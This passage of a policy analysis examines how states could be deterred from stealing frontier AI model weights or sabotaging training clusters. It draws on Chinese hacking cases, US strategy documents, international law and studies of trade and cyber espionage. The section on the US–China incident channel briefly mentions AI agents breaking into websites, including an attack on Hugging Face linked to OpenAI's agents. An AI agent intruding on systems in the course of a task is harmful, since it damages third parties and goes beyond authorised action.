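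The US government later concluded that China had resumed stealing trade secrets. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Secret Cyber Wars* describes a massive espionage operation in 2017 by APT10, a group believed to be linked to China's Ministry of State Security. In 2018 the British government blamed the same ministry for a campaign to steal intellectual property in Europe, Asia and the United States, according to The Strategist's *Combating the cyber heists that are costing the global economy*. The officers the United States indicted in 2014 belonged to China's army. China may therefore have moved some of the work from an exposed military unit to a civilian agency better at hiding it.

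The G20, a group of leading economies, had also promised in November 2015 to refrain from commercial cyber theft. Eight years later, The Strategist found that reported cases had risen markedly in number and severity. Better detection may explain part of that rise, but it still suggests that the promises had no lasting effect.

American pressure probably reduced Chinese theft for a year or two, though nobody can say by how much. Lonergan and Poznansky list the conditions a threat must meet to work, and the American threat of 2015 met most of them. The demand was clear and fairly narrow, sanctions looked likely, and they would have hurt Chinese companies that profited from the theft. Xi also had reason to believe that he could avoid them by agreeing. The United States had much less leverage after the summit, because it could not keep threatening the same sanctions without either imposing them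 or losing credibility.

### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Two more recent Chinese campaigns show that public exposure and modest punishment can achieve little. In May 2023, Microsoft and several governments publicly described the methods of Volt Typhoon, a group that American agencies accuse of breaking into critical infrastructure to prepare for later attacks. In early 2024, American officials removed the group's malware from hundreds of routers and revealed that it had kept access to some victims for at least five years.

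Salt Typhoon, which broke into American telephone companies, is mainly a spying operation. The US Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company over it in January 2025, and prosecutors have indicted members of other Chinese hacking groups. Neither the sanctions nor the indictments visibly ended the hacking. In August 2025, Hurel and Mott wrote that malicious activity against critical infrastructure was still mounting and that it was unclear whether deterrence measures had meaningfully reduced the frequency, scale or severity of such attacks.

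The threshold explanation fits both campaigns. China seems willing to accept exposure and sanctions for spying and for gaining access, but as far as anyone knows, Volt Typhoon hasn't used its access to cause damage. China may fear the response, or it may simply have no reason to black out an American city in peacetime. Lonergan and Poznansky quote a 2023 American intelligence assessment that Beijing would "almost certainly consider" attacking American infrastructure if it thought war was imminent. Threats may therefore be keeping China from using its access without persuading it to give the access up.

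Harsh threats of punishment often fail, though some people blame governments for not punishing attackers enough. The sanctions over Salt Typhoon were mild compared with what China could learn by listening to American telephone calls. The Stimson Center (2025) recommends that states develop credible ways of imposing consequences and publish what they would regard as a use of force or an armed attack. But Lonergan and Poznansky cite Obama's "red line" on Syrian chemical weapons and years of severe sanctions on North Korea as harsher measures that failed. Sanctions did help bring Iran to a nuclear agreement in 2015, but many countries had applied them together for years, and an AI company whose latest model will be out of date in a few months can't wait that long.

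### Persistent engagement

The United States has partly replaced threats with continuous action. Under persistent engagement, a policy it adopted in 2018, Cyber Command enters foreign networks to learn what hackers are planning and disrupt them before they reach American targets. The policy follows from the constant-contact explanation. Fischerkeller and Harknett later wrote *Cyber Persistence Theory* with Emily Goldman, an American cyber strategist. The book's examples include American operations against Islamic State's online propaganda, according to a review published by NDU Press (2023). At a NATO conference in May 2025, Goldman said the United States wanted to limit opponents' options before they acted instead of responding to their last move.

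Persistent engagement mostly raises the cost of attacking and lowers the chance of success. A hacking group that loses its servers every month has to keep replacing them, even if its government fears no punishment. Persistent engagement could therefore protect an AI company without anyone proving who was behind an attack, though Cyber Command would still need to find the servers in time.

Valeriano and Jensen think the policy is dangerous. A state that finds American hackers in its networks can't easily tell whether they came to stop an attack or prepare one, so it may respond as if it were under attack. They would prefer stronger defences, shared intelligence and limited counterstrikes. RUSI, the British think tank where Hurel and Mott work, also warns that operations under the policy do not produce restraint simply by harming a rival, because they can affect what the rival expects to gain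 as well as what it expects to lose, and at several points.

There has been no sign so far of the escalation that Valeriano and Jensen feared, but little sign of restraint either. Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon both operated while the policy was in force. They might have done more without it, but nobody outside the intelligence services has the evidence to tell.

### Attacks that never appear in the data

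Every dataset on cyber conflict leaves out attacks that states decided against and attacks that nobody discovered. This makes it very hard to measure deterrence by counting incidents. Suppose that hostile states consider 100 attacks on each of two countries. The first country deters 80 and discovers 10 of the other 20. The second deters none and discovers 10 of the 100. Both countries record 10 attacks despite the large difference in deterrence.

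The same problem affects the rates of retaliation and concession. A threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out, so it adds nothing to the count of successful punishments.

Researchers can partly correct for this by including years without a known attack. Many studies of war use the directed dyad-year as their unit of observation, meaning one possible attacker, one possible target and one year. China's conduct towards the United States in 2015 is one observation, and American conduct towards China that year is another. Because years with and without known attacks are both in the data, researchers can test whether attacks are rarer when the target has made stronger threats.

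This still counts only known attacks, and it can also mislead because governments make the most threats against the states that attack them most. A simple comparison might therefore suggest that threats cause attacks. A sudden change in the threat, as in 2015, gives better evidence if little else changes at the same time, but much else was changing in China then.

### Deterring the theft of weights

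Punishment looks unlikely to stop a leading state from trying to steal frontier model weights. In the earlier calculation, a victim had about a 20% chance of noticing a theft, recognising it and identifying the thief. If the victim then responded one time in three, the response would have to do about 570 in damage to outweigh an expected gain of 40. That is more than eleven times the figure in the example, and far more than governments have usually imposed for espionage.

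The 2015 agreement is more encouraging, because even a temporary reduction in theft would be useful if stolen models soon lose their value. If open-weight models catch up in about four months, a two-year pause would protect several generations of models. But the decline in Chinese hacking after 2014 was in the number of intrusions, and one successful intrusion is enough to copy a model. Cutting 100 attempts to ten would greatly help American manufacturing as a whole, but might not protect the AI company whose weights China most wanted.

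The wording of the 2015 promise would also give a government that stole model weights an easy excuse. The promise covered only theft for commercial advantage, and the government could claim a military or intelligence purpose, since a frontier model is useful for those too. FireEye faced the same problem with stolen navigation technology, which could serve either purpose, and said it could not be sure of the motive without seeing how the thief used the data. A government that wanted to protect its weights would need a promise that covered stealing them for any purpose, and it would probably have to make the same promise about its rivals' models.

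### Deterring sabotage

Threats of punishment may have worked better against openly destructive attacks, although the evidence is indirect. No major power is publicly known to have used a cyber attack to cause lasting physical damage to another in peacetime. Fear of punishment could explain this, but so could weak tools or a lack of motive. The threat is largely untested because no such attack has forced a major power to decide whether to respond with force.

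Covert sabotage of a training run is harder to deter because the victim may never recognise it as an attack. In the earlier example, the saboteur expected to gain 40 and lose 54, but only because the victim responded to 80% of the attacks it identified. If the victim responded to only one in three, the expected loss would fall to 35 and the sabotage would go ahead. To prevent it, the victim would have to respond to more than 45% of the attacks it identified. If the attack were open enough for the victim to identify the culprit 60% of the time, the saboteur would expect to lose 62 even at the one-in-three response rate. A state that wanted to slow a rival's AI project would therefore have good reason to prefer damage that looks like a fault.

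Deterrence would also be weaker in a crisis. A government that thinks war is days away expects to suffer greatly whether or not it disables a training cluster, so the added punishment for doing so may seem small. It would then be most tempted to use any access it had hidden in the cluster during peacetime, especially since it might lose that access if the owner disconnected the site when war began.

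## What governments have threatened for attacks on AI assets

The United States has often promised to protect its AI industry, but it has not publicly said what it would do to a state that stole a frontier model's weights or sabotaged a training cluster. A foreign government has to guess the response from broader threats, international law and how the United States has handled lesser disputes.

### American policy

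The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) stated that foreign states "almost certainly" wanted to obtain American AI advances and use them for their own national security. It set a government policy of protecting the industry's intellectual property and infrastructure from foreign intelligence services, and helping companies where necessary. It gave intelligence officials 180 days to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways for foreign actors to disrupt them.

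All of this is a promise to defend AI companies, but the memorandum's section on foreign intelligence contains no threat against states that attack them. A classified annex might contain one, but a secret threat can deter only a government that learns of it privately.

According to Gekker and colleagues, the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan made American leadership in AI a core strategic goal and warned against adversaries free-riding on American innovation. A rival could infer from this that AI matters to Washington, but not what consequences it would face for stealing American AI.

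In *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, published in March 2026, the White House threatened to "impose consequences" on those who act against the United States and said it would not confine its responses to the "cyber" realm. As proof of its abilities, it cited its cyber support for the attack on Iran's nuclear sites and the capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. The strategy also listed data centres as critical infrastructure and promised to secure the data, infrastructure and models behind American AI, but it did not connect the threat to these assets.

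A foreign planner could still infer that wrecking a large data centre would bring a harsh response, as wrecking a power station would. The strategy is less likely to deter theft. The administration promised to "unveil and embarrass" online espionage and to pursue spies, but exposure and sanctions did not visibly stop the hackers behind Salt Typhoon.

### Proposals for a deterrence strategy

Gekker and colleagues argue that adversaries may reasonably regard stealing or sabotaging American AI as an acceptable risk. The US government has declared no consequences for such attacks and made no clear commitment to protect privately owned assets. Unlike an attack on a state-owned warship, a theft from an AI company could be seen as a commercial loss rather than an attack on the state.

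No office is responsible for extending existing deterrence policy to AI. A response could involve the State, Treasury, Commerce and Defense departments as well as the intelligence agencies, and each has its own reasons to delay. A dispute over smuggled chips shows the problem. American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024, but the Commerce Department did not put it on the Entity List, which bars companies from buying sensitive American technology without a licence, until November 2026. Before then, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had blamed his colleague at Commerce, saying that department "had the pen", according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

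Gekker and colleagues want the government to write a detailed, largely classified policy to guide officials in choosing a response, and a short public statement that is deliberately less specific. Outside researchers could first work out which responses suit the theft of weights, sabotage, attacks through suppliers and the coercion of staff. The policy would also need to cover how the government acts when it knows who attacked but can't prove it publicly. Gekker and colleagues think American agencies usually identify the source of major cyber operations, and that proving it publicly is harder.

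The internal policy could make a response more likely even if no adversary read it, because officials would have settled their disagreements and prepared sanctions in advance. But a higher chance of response would not be enough to deter theft in the earlier example, where the victim had only a 20% chance of identifying the thief. Even if the government always responded once the thief was identified, the response would have to do about 190 in damage, nearly four times the original 50, so the government would also need harsher penalties or better detection.

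The proposal comes from people with some commercial interest in AI security. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and assessments to AI companies and governments, and another co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. They disclose that several recommendations, such as those on auditing and security standards, could expand their markets. They don't list the deterrence strategy among these, but greater official concern about AI theft would probably help their businesses too. The strategy's place among the ten most important priorities reflects the judgement of only 14 workshop participants.

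### What international law allows

No general treaty forbids peacetime espionage, and most governments practise it. Many international lawyers therefore think spying is not unlawful in itself, although a spy's methods may be. A spy who copies model weights over a network commits a crime under American law, but the state that sent the spy may have broken no international rule. Some governments believe breaking into computers in another country violates its sovereignty, but Britain has rejected the idea of a separate sovereignty rule for cyberspace.

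Sabotage is more likely to be unlawful. The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force between states and preserves a state's right to defend itself against an "armed attack", but it defines neither term. The *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding study by international lawyers, compares the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of a physical one. Malware that shut down a cooling system and burned out a hall of chips could count as a use of force, because a bomb that did the same would. The case would be much weaker for poisoned training data that wasted three months of work without breaking anything. Governments disagree about whether economic loss or loss of function alone could ever be enough.

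| Attack | Likely legal position | Strongest lawful response |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights over a network | Perhaps no breach of international law | Unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats |
| Corrupting a training run without physical damage | Possibly a breach of sovereignty | Countermeasures |
| Destroying chips or power equipment | Possibly a use of force | Countermeasures, and perhaps self-defence |
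| Destroying a site and killing staff | Probably an armed attack | Necessary and proportionate force |

Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as disabling a server in another country, but that a victim state may use to make the responsible state stop. They must be proportionate and may not involve force. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, a broader view than many states take. The International Court of Justice has limited this right to the gravest uses of force.

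These limits affect which threats a rival would believe. The United States can indict hackers or restrict trade without proving that a theft broke international law, but a threat to bomb a foreign data centre over a copied file would be unlawful and hard to believe. Countermeasures also require proof that a state was responsible. In general, a state is legally responsible for private hackers only if it instructed, directed or controlled them. The American agencies' claim that Chinese firms distilled models "likely with Chinese government awareness" would not meet that test.

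### Whether the rules cover a private training cluster

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts, with members from the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair the services it provides to the public, if doing so would break their international obligations. The norm is voluntary, and each government decides what counts as critical.

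Private ownership doesn't prevent a training cluster from counting as critical infrastructure, since private companies also own much of the American power grid. New America, a Washington think tank, notes that Biden's 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure covered data centres. Trump ordered a review of that memorandum in 2025, but his administration's cyber strategy again included them. New America found no separate effort to set cybersecurity requirements for AI data centres, so a training cluster has roughly the same status as any other large data centre.

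The norm protects infrastructure that provides a service to the public, which some AI clusters may not do. A data centre that runs models for banks and hospitals clearly provides such a service, but a cluster still training an unreleased model does not, so a state that sabotaged that cluster could claim to have respected the norm. The norm also covers damage but not copying, so it does not protect weights from theft. The United States could reduce the doubt about sabotage by saying that it regards frontier training clusters as critical even before their models are released, though other governments would not have to agree.

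A cluster's location may matter more than its owner's nationality. An attack on an American company's cluster in Abu Dhabi would primarily violate the rights of the United Arab Emirates. The United States could impose sanctions, but its right to use force would be much weaker than if the cluster were on American soil. A declared policy would therefore have to specify whether it covered American clusters in other countries.

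### The response to distillation

Distillation does less harm than stealing a model's weights, so it is a low-stakes test of how the United States responds. On 23 July 2026, Bessent wrote that if Chinese firms' covert, industrial-scale distillation crossed into intellectual-property theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

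American officials also raised the matter privately with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

China's commerce ministry answered Bessent four days later. It told the United States to stop "smearing and sanction threats" and promised to take necessary measures, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026). The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) provides some support for this claim, citing a report that the developer Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model to help generate early training data. After the American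 agencies published their advisory in September, the ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

By late November 2026, there was no public sign that the United States had penalised anyone for distillation itself. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its first company additions since October 2025, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. One was a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, and the agencies accuse Alibaba of distillation. But the department listed the seven companies over the risk that they would divert chips, and Alibaba called its subsidiary's listing a mistake.

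The United States took other steps against Chinese AI. In October it ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese companies' AI products, and Beijing opposed the order, according to China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In November it restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent large numbers of advanced chips in other countries. Former American official Rush Doshi attributed that rule to the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. These steps may have hurt some of the companies accused of distillation, but they deter distillation only if those companies believe that stopping it would have prevented the restrictions.

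Fear of Chinese retaliation may help explain American restraint. Even before Bessent's threat, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). China could reasonably conclude that its own threats make an American response less likely.

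That conclusion might not hold for a theft of weights. Distillation is not generally illegal, and Bessent said only that penalties would be available if it became theft. The United States did sanction Linwei Ding's start-up and its alleged backers after his conviction, so it seems readier to punish when it has proof of an ordinary theft. But sanctions on a start-up would matter little to a state that had obtained a frontier model.

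### China's controls on its own models

China has begun to treat its most capable models as assets to protect. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The draft could also restrict the use of "world-leading" language models abroad, according to Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson.

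Chinese companies have already become more cautious. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the latest version of its main model, Qwen, without publishing the weights.

The proposed ban restricts what Chinese companies may export and does not threaten foreign hackers. It could still give China a stronger interest in rules against theft, because companies that keep their weights private can have them stolen. Charles Li, an analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson, thinks Beijing increasingly regards these hacking abilities as strategic assets.

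The ban could also make theft more attractive. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, limit the value of stolen weights. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights and open models fell from four months behind the leading closed models to eight, the thief in the earlier example would have an advantage for six months instead of two.

### The US–China incident channel

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where Beijing used "AI". Both governments expected the next exchange by the end of November.

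There has been little visible progress since then. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent outlined talks on testing advanced models before release, keeping humans in control and reporting serious incidents directly, but did not say whether the channel was working. A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. It is unclear whether the promised AI exchange took place.

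The governments also have to agree on what to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would likely trigger a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects countries to report only more serious incidents, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that each country would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents.

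The channel could strengthen deterrence by reducing false accusations, though it carries no threat. If a government warns its rival about a stray AI agent before the rival notices the break-in, that is good evidence that the break-in was an accident, because spies normally want to stay hidden. The same message after an accusation would be much weaker evidence. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents four days after the victim disclosed it. If the victim had been Chinese, an American warning would probably have come too late.

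### The case for and against a clear red line

A clear public promise to respond is more believable than a vague one because breaking it would embarrass the government in front of allies and rivals. But a clear promise also lets an attacker work out how much it can do without provoking a response.

Suppose a state can covertly delay a rival's training run by three months, which is worth 100 to it, or by two months, which is worth 60. Either attack uses resources worth 10, has a 40% chance of success and gives the victim a 20% chance of identifying the attacker. A response would do 200 in damage to the attacker. A successful attack would also harm the attacker, by 30 for the longer delay and 18 for the shorter. If the victim makes a vague threat, the attacker expects a response to 40% of identified attacks. If the victim sets a red line between the two delays, the attacker expects a response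 to 90% of identified attacks that aim for the longer delay and 10% of those that aim for the shorter.

| | Three-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 40 | 24 |
| Expected loss under a vague threat | 38 | 33 |
| Expected loss with a red line | 58 | 21 |

The vague threat deters only the shorter delay, and the red line deters only the longer one. Under the red line, the attacker could cause a two-month delay twice and do more damage than the attack that the red line prevented. Schelling called this salami tactics, because the attacker takes one thin slice at a time. But a victim that sets a red line doesn't have to promise to ignore smaller attacks. If it kept the chance of a response to them above 17%, it would deter both delays. A government could therefore be clear about how it would respond to the worst attacks and deliberately vague about the rest.

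If the United States threatened retaliation only for stolen weights, a foreign intelligence service could steal training methods instead, which may stay useful for longer. A threat covering all AI secrets would close that gap, but few governments would believe that the United States would retaliate every time an engineer took a document to a new job.

A red line can also force a government to act before it is ready. A company or security firm might publicly accuse a foreign state while American agencies were still unsure, and the president would then have to punish a possibly innocent country or appear to back down. Gekker and colleagues therefore want to keep some flexibility, including when the suspect disputes the evidence. The government could promise serious consequences for any state it concludes was responsible, without naming the penalty or setting a deadline. That would weaken the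 promise somewhat, since a reluctant president could always say the investigation was continuing.

Gekker and colleagues also warn that naming AI assets as strategic could advertise their value and vulnerability. This risk seems small for frontier AI as a whole. Foreign services already treated AI as a priority target, according to a 2024 American intelligence assessment that they cite, and AI companies announce their largest clusters themselves. A list of the sites, suppliers or unreleased models that the government most wanted to protect would be much more useful to an attacker. A public statement could cover all frontier weights and training clusters, and the list could stay in the classified policy.

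## Whether economic interdependence deters

A state might leave a rival's training cluster alone because destroying it would damage the attacker's own economy. In the condition for deterrence, E is the harm that a successful attack does to the attacker. Economic interdependence works even if nobody identifies the attacker or is willing to retaliate, so it could help where threats of punishment are weakest. But the harm has to be large, and economic ties can also give a state reasons to attack.

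### Trade and war

Montesquieu argued in 1748 that trade makes countries less likely to fight, and the usual explanation is that war would interrupt the trade. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) used data from 1950 to 2000 and found that two countries were less likely to fight the more they traded with each other, but more likely to fight the more they traded with everyone else. A country with many other partners can replace the trade it loses, so it loses less from a war with any one of them.

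Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, repeated Martin and colleagues' analysis for 1976 to 2014 and could only partly reproduce their results. He found the same pattern when he compared disputes with trade in the same year, but neither effect was statistically significant when he used trade from four years earlier, as the original analysis did.

Ito then built a model that compares each pair of countries with itself in other years. Between democracies, more trade went with slightly fewer military disputes. Doubling trade lowered the yearly chance of a dispute by less than 0.05 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 0.44%. His estimates imply that the effect is only about a quarter as strong between a democracy and an authoritarian state, such as the United States and China. Supply-chain ties, in which one country's products go into another's exports, kept about three-fifths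 of their effect in these mixed pairs. That is more encouraging for AI, since its hardware passes through several countries.

This evidence doesn't prove that trade causes peace, because countries may trade more with those they don't expect to fight. Oppenheimer (2025), in *Digital Interdependence and Power Politics*, found this reverse effect among the networks that make up the internet. There are tens of thousands of them, and their operators agree among themselves how to exchange data. In eight years of monthly records, a treaty between two countries was associated with 58% more agreements to send data directly between their networks. Oppenheimer attributes this to operators avoiding partners in countries from which they expect cyber attacks. State-owned networks behaved no differently from the rest, which suggests that governments weren't directing the choice.

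If he is right, some of the ties that might restrain an attacker weaken as relations get worse, so they would be weakest in a crisis, when they are most needed.

### Dependence as a weapon

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe another danger in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many global networks run through a few hubs, and a state that controls a hub can spy on what passes through it or cut others off. In 2012, for example, Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. The internet has hubs too. Oppenheimer cites measurements from 2018 in which 84% of Brazilian users' traffic to popular websites passed through the United States.

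Dependence therefore affects two terms in the condition for deterrence. A country that relies on a rival's technology has more to lose if that technology stops working, which raises E, but also more to gain from stealing the technology and becoming independent, which raises B. A successful theft also reduces the country's dependence, which weakens the restraint on a later attack.

Dependence can also discourage the victim from retaliating. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts, and some foreign carmakers soon had to stop production lines. In October it announced much broader controls. Within weeks China and the United States agreed on a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule extending its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. An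 American president deciding whether to punish a Chinese theft of model weights would have to consider which exports China might restrict in response.

### Entanglement in cyberspace

Nye's best evidence for entanglement comes from finance. In 2009 the Chinese army urged the government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out that this would be very costly for China, and the government sided with the bank.

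The example shows that Chinese leaders consider such costs, but in that case the central bank knew about the proposal and could object. Officials planning a secret cyber operation might not consult the central bank or any ministry that would have to deal with the economic damage, so those who approve the attack may not know how much the state could lose.

Soesanto argues in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited* that no example shows entanglement deterring in cyberspace, and offers several counterexamples. Allies spy on each other, as documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed. About a month after Xi Jinping promised in 2015 not to support commercial hacking, Chinese hackers planted malware at an aircraft-servicing company in New Jersey and later stole its data, according to an American indictment. Hackers with suspected links to North Korea have targeted security researchers in China, North Korea's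 treaty ally and indispensable economic partner.

These three cases involve spying, which usually does the spy's own economy no harm, so they are weak evidence on whether entanglement prevents destructive attacks. Soesanto's remaining example is more relevant. In 2017 attackers infected a Saudi oil refinery with Triton, a program designed to disable industrial safety systems. FireEye concluded that a Russian government institute had supported the intrusion, although Russia wanted good relations with Saudi Arabia. But Russia exports oil too, so an accident at a Saudi refinery might have done little harm to its economy, which makes Triton poor evidence about an attack that would seriously damage the attacker's own economy.

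Jasper, in a thesis on American cyber strategy, also doubts that entanglement changes attackers' behaviour, arguing that it lacks the capability, credibility and communication that deterrence requires. Credibility seems less of a problem for entanglement than for threats, because destroying a data centre that both countries use will hurt both, whether or not anyone has promised that it will. Communication may matter more, since planners who don't know that companies in their own country use the data centre have no reason to spare it.

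In *Conceptualizing Cyber Deterrence by Entanglement*, the political scientist Aaron Brantly (2018) proposes that states deliberately create "technical entanglement", in which countries depend on each other within cyberspace, so that neither wants to disrupt or degrade a system. Two countries' AI companies might rely on the same cloud provider, for instance. But companies would have to keep those ties during a crisis, and Oppenheimer's results suggest that many would start cutting them beforehand. Shared systems also give each side more ways to reach the other's data.

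### Why theft and sabotage differ

Stealing model weights does almost no direct harm to the thief. The owner's copy keeps working, so customers, suppliers and shareholders may notice nothing. Any of the thief's own companies that use the model through the owner's service can keep using it.

Trade can still help deter theft, because a country that exports a lot has more to lose from sanctions. The threat of sanctions was part of the pressure on China in 2015. But sanctions also hurt companies in the country that imposes them, which makes its government more reluctant to act. If more trade doubled the harm from sanctions but halved the chance that the victim would impose them, the thief's expected punishment would stay the same.

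Sabotage is different because the damage can spread. A destroyed data centre may have served customers in the attacker's country. Share prices may fall worldwide, suppliers may lose orders, and malware may infect computers its makers did not target.

In the earlier sabotage example, the attacker lost 30 through economic entanglement if its attack succeeded, which had a 40% chance of happening. Entanglement therefore accounted for only 12 of its expected loss of 118, and most of the rest came from punishment. Entanglement matters more when punishment is unlikely. In the covert version, the victim responded to one in three identified attacks, and the attacker expected to gain 40 and lose 35. Raising its loss from a successful attack from 30 to 42 would have deterred it.

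Without any threat of punishment, the harm to the attacker's own country would have to exceed 75 to outweigh a benefit of 100. Few attacks on a single company would do that much harm. Entanglement is therefore more likely to deter sabotage when combined with a modest threat of punishment than on its own.

### Trade and known cyber operations

Akoto (2021), in *International trade and cyber conflict*, tested how the type of trade affects state-sponsored cyber attacks. More trade between different industries, such as soybeans for computers, was associated with more attacks, while more trade within the same industry, such as cars for cars, was associated with fewer. The strength of both effects depended on each type's share of a country's total trade.

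Akoto connects the pattern to a shortage of proprietary information. A country that sells raw materials and buys computers lacks the knowledge to make them, and hacking is one way to get it. Countries that sell each other similar goods have a smaller knowledge gap. He also found that states with a heavy concentration of high-tech industries, including aerospace, computers and pharmaceuticals, were more likely to spy through computer networks.

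Akoto (2024), in *Who spies on whom?*, looked only at economic espionage and compared the complexity of different countries' products. The more two countries differed in complexity, the less likely they were to spy on each other. He argues that this is because stolen information is most useful to a country that can already make something similar. A country without chip factories, for example, can do little with stolen plans for one.

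The two studies measure different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. One finds more hacking where countries trade different goods, and the other finds more where they make similar ones. Two countries can both make advanced electronics, for example, while one mostly sells finished devices and the other sells the chips inside them. The American and Chinese AI industries arguably fit both patterns. Chinese companies have wanted American-designed chips that they couldn't yet match, and they also have the engineers to use a stolen model.

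Akoto uses this work to argue against trade restrictions in *Blocking Exports and Raising Tariffs is a Bad Defense Against Cyber Espionage*, an article for general readers. He says rivalry between similar industries predicts spying better than dependence does. In his example, hackers stole trade secrets from the American solar manufacturer SolarWorld in 2012, and Chinese companies then developed competing products based on the stolen designs. Cutting trade would leave such rivalries in place, and it might push intelligence agencies to steal what their countries' companies could no longer buy.

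His "definitive no" on whether cutting trade ties would protect American innovations is stronger than these studies can support. The studies compare countries with different industries and trade patterns, but don't follow what happens when one country deliberately cuts another off. They also rely on known operations, and security companies may be better at finding hackers in rich countries with advanced industries.

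Openness to trade did not reliably predict which states kept hacking in Akoto's study of persistent attackers, summarised in American University's *William Akoto, Cyber Conflict as Statecraft*. Even countries with strong economic ties continued covert campaigns. This is evidence against the idea that general prosperity through trade makes governments give up hacking. But openness measures a country's trade with the whole world, so we can't infer from it whether China would spare a particular American data centre that Chinese companies depend on.

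Political systems may matter more than trade. Hunter, Albert and colleagues (2022) studied 143 states from 2005 to 2013 and found that democratic institutions made states less likely to start cyber attacks. This fits Ito's finding that trade restrains democracies most, although Ito studied military disputes, not cyber attacks. Because China is not a democracy, these findings give little reason to expect that its trade with the United States will deter it.

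### Export controls and spying

Yoo and Lee (2026), in *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage*, tested whether countries spy more on those that impose export sanctions on them. Their data covered 747,716 directed dyad-years from 2001 to 2020, each pairing a possible spy with a possible victim in a single year. For each pair, they counted that year's known state espionage incidents and recorded whether the possible victim had imposed export sanctions on the possible spy.

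In the main model, which uses 711,044 of these observations, countries under export sanctions carried out about 2.5 times as many known spying operations against the sanctioning country as they otherwise would have (plausible range 1.2 to 5.4). The estimate was 2.9 when the model included only pairs of countries with a realistic chance of conflict, and about 2 in another dataset that included hackers with no state backing.

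A simple comparison could mislead because a country might impose sanctions in response to spying, or because an older quarrel might cause both. Yoo and Lee tried to deal with this in two steps:

1. They estimated how likely each country was to impose export sanctions on the other. They used the previous year's sanctions, how similarly the two countries voted at the United Nations, how much the target depended on trade, and how democratic both countries were. The difference between this estimate and what happened is the residual. If the model gave sanctions a 10% chance and the country imposed them, the residual is 0.9.
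2. They then estimated the number of spying operations, using the sanctions, the residual and other factors such as rivalry and hacking ability. If a hidden quarrel drives both sanctions and spying, the residual should capture some of its influence, so that it doesn't all count as an effect of sanctions.

The method works only if the previous year's sanctions, UN votes and trade dependence affect spying solely through current sanctions. (Yoo and Lee treated democracy as a possible direct influence.) This is a strong assumption, because countries that vote against each other at the UN may spy on each other out of hostility, with or without sanctions. Trade may also affect hacking directly, as Akoto found. Because hacking operations take time to prepare, last year's sanctions may lead to spying this year even if they have since ended.

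Yoo and Lee found no statistically significant effect of the residual, which they take as a sign that hidden factors are not distorting the result. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large distortion, and the test depends on the same assumption. Their model also compares different pairs of countries instead of following each pair over time. Long-standing hostility between the United States and countries such as Iran could therefore explain part of the result, if their measure of rivalry misses some of that hostility. In the model, rivalry multiplies the expected number of operations by nearly 140.

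Uneven public reporting of incidents is another problem. The United States imposes export sanctions on many countries and has many security companies that publish reports on hackers. Researchers might therefore see more spying against countries that impose sanctions, even if sanctions had no effect on spying.

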